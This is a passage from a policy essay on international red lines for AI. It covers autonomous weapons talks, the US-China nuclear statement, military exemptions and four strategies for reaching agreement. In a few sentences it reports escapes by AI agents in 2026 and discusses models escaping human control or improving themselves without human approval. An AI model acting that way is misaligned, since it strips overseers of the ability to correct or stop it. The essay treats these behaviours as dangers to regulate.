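Many campaigners would say the officer lacks meaningful human control, because nobody can judge the actual attack or stop it. Others would say the officer exercised enough judgement by setting the limits. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that the same question arose in 2025, when it was asked whether people can exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target.

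The experts did make progress on defining which weapons the question covers. The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) described weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention. In September, just before the experts adopted their report, In den Bosch explained that the final definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. The drone in the example counts as an autonomous weapon because it picks its own targets from a general class, while a weapon sent against one particular formation that soldiers had already identified does not.

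They agreed on the phrase "control and human judgment" but did not settle how much control the officer needs. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose the form that control takes. Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on applying control and judgment. These governments could all accept the phrase because each could keep its own interpretation.

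One practical argument for the looser interpretation is that an enemy can jam a drone's radio link, which makes a drone that needs live approval useless. Live approval can also be an empty formality, since an operator who has to approve 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each. A useful standard would therefore have to specify what the operator must know, how much time they must have, and whether they can call off the attack.

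### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's official summary echoed this.

Their governments' only formal talks on AI, held six months earlier, had gone badly. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the China specialist Ryan Hass calls those talks "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The nuclear statement was easier to agree on because neither president is likely to have wanted a machine to make this decision, and neither country had to cancel a weapon, admit an inspector or restrict a company. The United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022, so it gave up nothing new.

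The statement does not define "human control" or specify where "the decision" begins. It rules out a computer that launches missiles on its own, but does not clearly cover AI that detects an attack, recommends a response or chooses targets, any of which could determine what a president does.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. An AI warning system detects every real attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. Over a million days it would produce about one true alarm and ten false ones, so each alarm would have only a 9% chance of being real. A president with ten minutes to decide and a screen that shows "attack detected" might not know that. If the president ordered a launch, the country would still have kept to the 2024 statement, because a human would have made the decision.

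Donald Trump and Xi do not appear to have reaffirmed it together. The passages on AI that both governments published after their September 2026 meeting do not repeat it, and neither does Xinhua's account of the November meeting. Neither government has publicly withdrawn it. American law still supports the same principle, because a defence act from December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. A joint reaffirmation would require little of either government, so its absence suggests that they have not made the subject a priority.

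### One model for civilians and soldiers

A red line for civilian AI alone would be hard to apply because versions of the same model can serve both civilian and national security customers. Businesses use Anthropic's Claude to write software and answer customers' questions, and Anthropic also makes versions of it for US national security agencies. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

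Suppose a treaty banned civilian models that could carry out a serious cyberattack on their own, but exempted military ones. If Claude had this ability, Anthropic could train the public version to refuse requests for cyberattacks and supply the armed forces with a version that did not refuse. Both versions would come from the same training run and would probably keep the underlying ability. If a regulator banned the shared model, the armed forces would lose it too. Allowing it would mean that a thief, or a customer who got past the safeguards, could use the ability.

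The AI Act partly addresses this problem. It exempts only systems with an exclusively military or security purpose, so it still covers a model that also has civilian customers, although the armed forces can use that model outside the Act. A developer could also train a model under a defence contract and later release a civilian version. That version would have to comply, but no civilian regulator would have supervised the training, when a dangerous ability might first have appeared.

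Developers that set their own limits on military use can face pressure to drop them. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but in February 2026 Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. A government that reacted this way to two conditions from an American company would probably resist similar conditions from a foreign auditor even more strongly.

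### Is the exemption worth its price?

States have accepted binding AI rules that exclude defence but resisted rules that cover it, which is the best evidence that agreement requires an exemption. The United States and Israel both signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, but opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons two years later. The comparison is imperfect because the American government changed in between.

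Civilian rules can also affect some military AI, because private companies build most of the leading models. When a company sells models to both armed forces and the public, rules on how it trains, tests and protects them affect both groups.

But states have sometimes accepted limits on their armed forces. They have banned biological and chemical weapons, and in 1995 the members of the Geneva weapons convention banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely in war. Military systems therefore do not always need an exemption. Armies could do without blinding lasers, but many now want autonomous drones.

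Exempting military systems also leaves the main reason for racing in place. If the United States and China each fear that the other's military will gain a decisive lead, limits on chatbots and office software will not reassure them.

How much an agreement loses depends on the red line:

| Red line | Who might want to cross it | What a military and security exemption leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Criminals | Almost nothing |
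| Help with biological weapons | Terrorists and secret state programmes | Little in law, because a treaty already bans these weapons |
| Autonomous cyberattacks | Criminals, armed forces and spies | Many of the most capable attackers |
| Mass surveillance | Mostly governments | Much of what the ban is meant to stop |
| Self-improvement without human approval | Developers and governments seeking a lead | Possibly the most advanced projects |

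The military exemption is worth accepting for the first two, but it could leave a ban on mass surveillance or self-improvement with little effect. A model that escapes human control is just as dangerous if an army trained it, and a government could move a company's riskiest research into a defence programme to avoid the rules.

Governments could narrow the exemption to cover how soldiers use a model but not how its developer trains, tests and contains it. Armed forces would keep their freedom to use AI in war, but the red lines on self-improvement and loss of control would apply to military projects. Regulators would then need access to defence laboratories, which governments wrote the exemptions to prevent.

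## What could break the stalemate?

Governments could try at least four strategies. They could start with one narrow ban, prepare a treaty for use after a disaster, agree now on limits that take effect only if the danger grows, or let a group of willing countries go ahead without the rest. They could combine these strategies, but each leaves serious obstacles in place.

### Start with a ban that almost nobody opposes

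One example of this strategy is the ban on AI-made biological weapons that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council in September 2026. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted narrow agreements first. He also asked for common testing standards, better ways to verify what models can do, and an international system for reporting serious incidents, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News). At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio went much further and asked for frontier AI to be licensed.

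Amodei's first step is attractive because rivalry hardly affects it. The United States and China would both suffer from a pandemic that terrorists started with a chatbot's help, and neither would gain an advantage by allowing one.

However, the ban would add very little to governments' existing obligations. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has 189 members, according to The Washington Times (2025). It forbids them to develop or stockpile biological weapons "whatever their origin or method of production", which already covers a pathogen that AI helped to design. Each member must also stop anyone on its territory from making such weapons. But the convention does not clearly prevent a developer from releasing a model that can guide a novice through the process, because the model is not a weapon.

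A useful ban would therefore be a system red line. Governments would make developers test each model's ability to help with biological weapons and withhold any model that helped substantially. Some countries would have to give up more under this ban than under a promise. Chinese developers, for example, might have to withhold some of their best open-weight models. A ban that required no country to give anything up would probably not restrict those models.

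The convention also has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades. Governments could check part of an AI ban immediately by testing open-weight models, but models that a developer keeps private are much harder to check. Amodei told the Council that AI might become "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one or two years, whereas Harack and colleagues think reliable checks on data-centre computing would take about five years.

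The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, but these requests do not commit China to any particular limit.

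A biological ban might get past the American objection because states could attach it to the existing Biological Weapons Convention without creating a new body. Donald Trump has shown some interest in the convention. In September 2025 he promised the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce it with an AI verification system, a promise that Fluegel (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, called unexpected. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, criticized the plan for lacking detail. Trump was also not proposing to use the convention to restrain AI.

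The convention's members are due to hold a review conference by the end of 2027. If the United States and China used it to support a duty to test models, that would be good evidence that starting small can work. A declaration that didn't require testing would suggest that states will agree only to what they have already promised.

Even a successful limited agreement might not lead to a broader one. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water after failing to agree on a complete ban. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later. But it also weakened public pressure for a complete ban, and the two superpowers carried out more than a thousand further tests underground. A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons could reassure voters in the same way while AI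 developers continued to automate their own research.

OpenAI's Sam Altman put more of the responsibility on companies. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) reports that he urged developers not to build systems whose alignment, monitoring and safety they could not adequately assure. "Beating companies in a competitive race is not a reason to make rash decisions," he said. A company can follow this advice without a treaty, but nobody can enforce it. Companies that slowed down together might also break competition law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already face an antitrust lawsuit in the United States, which the magazine covered under the headline "AI Safety or Collusion?"

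Altman also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents, which is similar to the last part of Amodei's plan. The US-China incident channel could be a start, although the two governments have not yet defined what counts as an incident. Shared reports would help governments judge the danger, but would not prevent it.

### Have a treaty ready for a crisis

Chatham House thinks that only a crisis may make rapid progress possible, and it expects the opportunity to be brief. It therefore recommends that governments draft treaties in advance, with red lines included, in separate parts that they could adopt quickly. National AI safety institutes would need legal powers to act in an emergency, and engineers would need ways to shut down or repair a dangerous model.

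This strategy addresses the lack of political will and some of the slowness of diplomacy. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 is good evidence for it. Five months later, states adopted two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on emergency help. They could act that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years.

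Chatham House finds a similar pattern in the financial crisis of 2007–08. Governments worked through the G20 to turn an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which still monitors the world's financial system. By contrast, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost an estimated $8 billion, but led to few international rules. Chatham House says this was because no institution had authority over the problem or had prepared a plan.

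But both Chernobyl conventions were about responding to accidents, and neither limited how a country could build or run a reactor. A convention on reactor safety followed only in 1994, and it has no penalties. An AI disaster might similarly produce a warning system quickly and a red line much later, if at all.

Frightened governments can also write bad rules that last. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime but did not define terrorism. Some governments used the resulting laws against their opponents, and the order is still in force. After an AI disaster, the Council could order every state to stop "dangerous" models and let each state decide which models were dangerous. A government could then ban a foreign competitor's products and claim to be complying with the order.

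Drafting early makes this less likely, because lawyers can define the terms before anyone is frightened. It also gives poorer countries a chance to take part. Chatham House notes that they had little influence over the financial rules written after 2008, although the crisis had hurt them too. An expiry date would be a further safeguard, but legislators can keep extending it, as the US Congress did with surveillance powers it had passed as temporary in 2001.

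Whether a disaster would push states to agree depends largely on what kind it is. In the 2008 financial crisis, all the large economies lost money at once, and experts broadly understood how the damage spread. If an AI-run cyberattack hit only the United States and Washington blamed Beijing, both might speed up their military AI programmes. COVID-19 harmed both the United States and China, and they argued about where it came from.

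A disaster could also be too large to recover from. In July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). Chatham House does not recommend waiting either, but its strategy would do nothing to prevent the first disaster.

The escapes by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were not a fair test of preparing treaty texts in advance, because they did too little damage and the Security Council had no text ready to adopt. If governments had a finished draft when a much worse incident occurred and still did not adopt it, the case for preparing texts would be considerably weaker.

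### Agree now on a limit that takes effect later

The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would not wait for a disaster. Governments would commit themselves in advance to stop work that auditors found too dangerous. It would work as follows:

1. Governments set a training compute threshold. Developers below it carry on as before.
2. A developer above it must pass audits of its model, its information security and its internal governance.
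3. An international network of AI safety institutes oversees the audits.
4. If the network finds the risk unacceptable, it can order a pause in development.

Crossing the threshold triggers the audits, and the auditors' finding triggers the pause. In a 2024 article in *Time*, Barten described a wider halt, in which all the signatories, including at least the United States and China, would stop any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The scope of the halt matters to whoever is ahead, because competitors can use the pause to catch up if only the model that fails has to stop.

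A treaty would also need a rule for ending the pause. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a framework convention, which Scholefield and colleagues review, that would ban development above an unacceptable level of risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. Developers would then have a reason to invest in those mechanisms, but the auditors would have to decide which ones were adequate.

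The main advantage of making a pause conditional on a trigger is that governments could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Suppose each country would lose 20 units of economic value from a pause. A government that sees a 10% chance of ever reaching the trigger could reasonably sign because it expects to lose only 2. One that sees a 60% chance expects to lose 12, but it could also reasonably sign because it thinks the danger is real enough to justify the loss.

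But if auditors later found a dangerous model, the doubtful government would face the full cost of 20 and have a strong motive to dispute the finding. Anthropic's threshold for research speed has already caused such a dispute.

The rule for ordering a pause would therefore be critical. Suppose three institutes each test a model. Each correctly identifies a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly condemns a safe one 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent:

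| Institutes that must agree | Dangerous models paused | Safe models paused |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 27% |
| Two of the three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three institutes to agree looks like the best compromise, but if the institutes were American, Chinese and British, two of them could stop the third country's leading developer. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept that. Institutes that used the same tests would also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement by two would be less reliable than the table suggests. Requiring all three to agree would give each country a veto and miss almost half of the dangerous models.

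Governments could instead make the pause automatic unless members voted to lift it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar rule, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025. Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, but they refused to recognise it. A great power could likewise ignore an automatic pause, even if it were legally bound to stop.

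The institutes would also need far more money. Chatham House points out that Britain's first £100 million for its institute, meant to last two years, is less than major AI companies spend in a week. The treaty would still need good tests, a threshold that adjusted as training became more efficient, and a way to find secret projects.

Governments could try enforcing red lines at home first. If a leading AI power gave its own institute the authority to stop a domestic company's training run, and the institute used it, a foreign government would have more reason to believe the international version could work. The voluntary American testing framework does not give testers this authority.

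### Begin with the countries that are willing

A coalition could act without the consent of every government. Britain would like to lead on the issue. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as a possible bridge between other countries (Carter, 2026, *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US*). In a speech on 30 November, he called on nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (summarised in Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

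Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of the G20's work and seek a single set of global standards for safe development. The plan is still vague. When an MP asked in November whether the priorities would include AI-assisted cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure, the government promised cooperation on "both opportunities and risks" and full details after the Miami summit in December, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

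The G20 is poorly suited to a coalition of the willing because it decides by consensus. Britain can choose the agenda but cannot secure a limit that the United States opposes. The G7 is smaller but also includes the United States. Countries that wanted a binding limit soon would probably have to sign their own treaty.

Common testing standards would be easier to agree on, because Washington already accepts the exchange of best practices. Government testing institutes from nine countries and the EU formed a network in November 2024, without China, and have since run joint tests. If they agreed on how to measure a model's ability to help with biological weapons, governments would have one of the details that a red line needs. A good sign of progress would be a regulator restricting a model because of another country's test result.

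Lawyers have also called for faster action. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that the warnings from AI companies demand urgent international legal efforts. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under Barack Obama. International law offers several routes:

- **A separate treaty.** Willing states could agree on general duties first and add detailed protocols later. The treaty would bind only the states that joined.
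- **A Security Council resolution.** In 2004 the Council ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. It could add a duty to control AI models that help make them, unless a permanent member used its veto.
- **An opinion from the International Court of Justice.** A majority in the General Assembly could ask the court what states must already do to prevent their AI developers from harming other countries. The court gave such an opinion on climate change in July 2025. The opinion would not be binding, but neither the United States nor China could veto the request.

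Some legal scholars doubt that states should start with law. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) asks whether states should use international law to govern AI at all, even if some international governance is desirable.

A coalition of willing states can avoid vetoes and the need for consensus, but a small one would have little economic influence over the countries outside it. After talks in Geneva failed to produce a complete ban on landmines, such a coalition negotiated one in about a year and signed it in 1997. More than 160 countries joined and the trade in landmines almost disappeared, although the United States, China and Russia stayed out.

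### Would no agreement be better than a partial one?

The landmine treaty also supports the case against coalitions. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, announced in 2025 that they would leave it. They had given up a weapon that Russia kept, and they wanted it back after Russia invaded Ukraine.

An AI agreement could create the same problem on a larger scale. If careful countries stopped their most advanced work while others continued, the least careful governments and companies would have the most powerful systems. War on the Rocks, a defence and security website, raises the question of whether policymakers should accept stricter standards when AI could give their adversaries a decisive advantage in war. Shlomit Wagman argues that inspections can reduce the need for trust, but they can do so only among countries that have agreed to them.

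The Trump administration objects even to agreements that would bind everyone. In February 2026 Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, because AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). His objection is partly a prediction that international rules would be slow and clumsy, which is plausible given how quickly compute thresholds have become outdated. It applies less to a short agreement with one clear ban.

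The danger of an agreement that binds only cautious countries depends on what it restricts. A country could fall behind a rival if it stopped developing more capable models, but it would lose very little by testing whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, or by reporting serious incidents, even if no other country did the same. The many countries without a frontier developer would give up little by accepting even a limit on development, but for the same reason their participation would do little to make the world safer.

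A treaty can protect cautious countries by taking effect only once their rivals have joined. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests did this by naming 44 states that had to ratify it first. The United States and China signed but never ratified, and 30 years later it is still not in force. The Montreal Protocol instead took effect once its members accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it restricted. Under a similar rule for AI computing power, the United States would still have a veto, because more than half of the world's AI supercomputing capacity is there.

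States could avoid giving anyone that veto by having the treaty's obligations take effect at different times. Testing and incident reporting would bind members as soon as they joined, while a limit on development would begin only after both the United States and China had ratified. Cautious countries would not have to limit development alone, but the treaty would leave the most dangerous work unrestricted until both had ratified.
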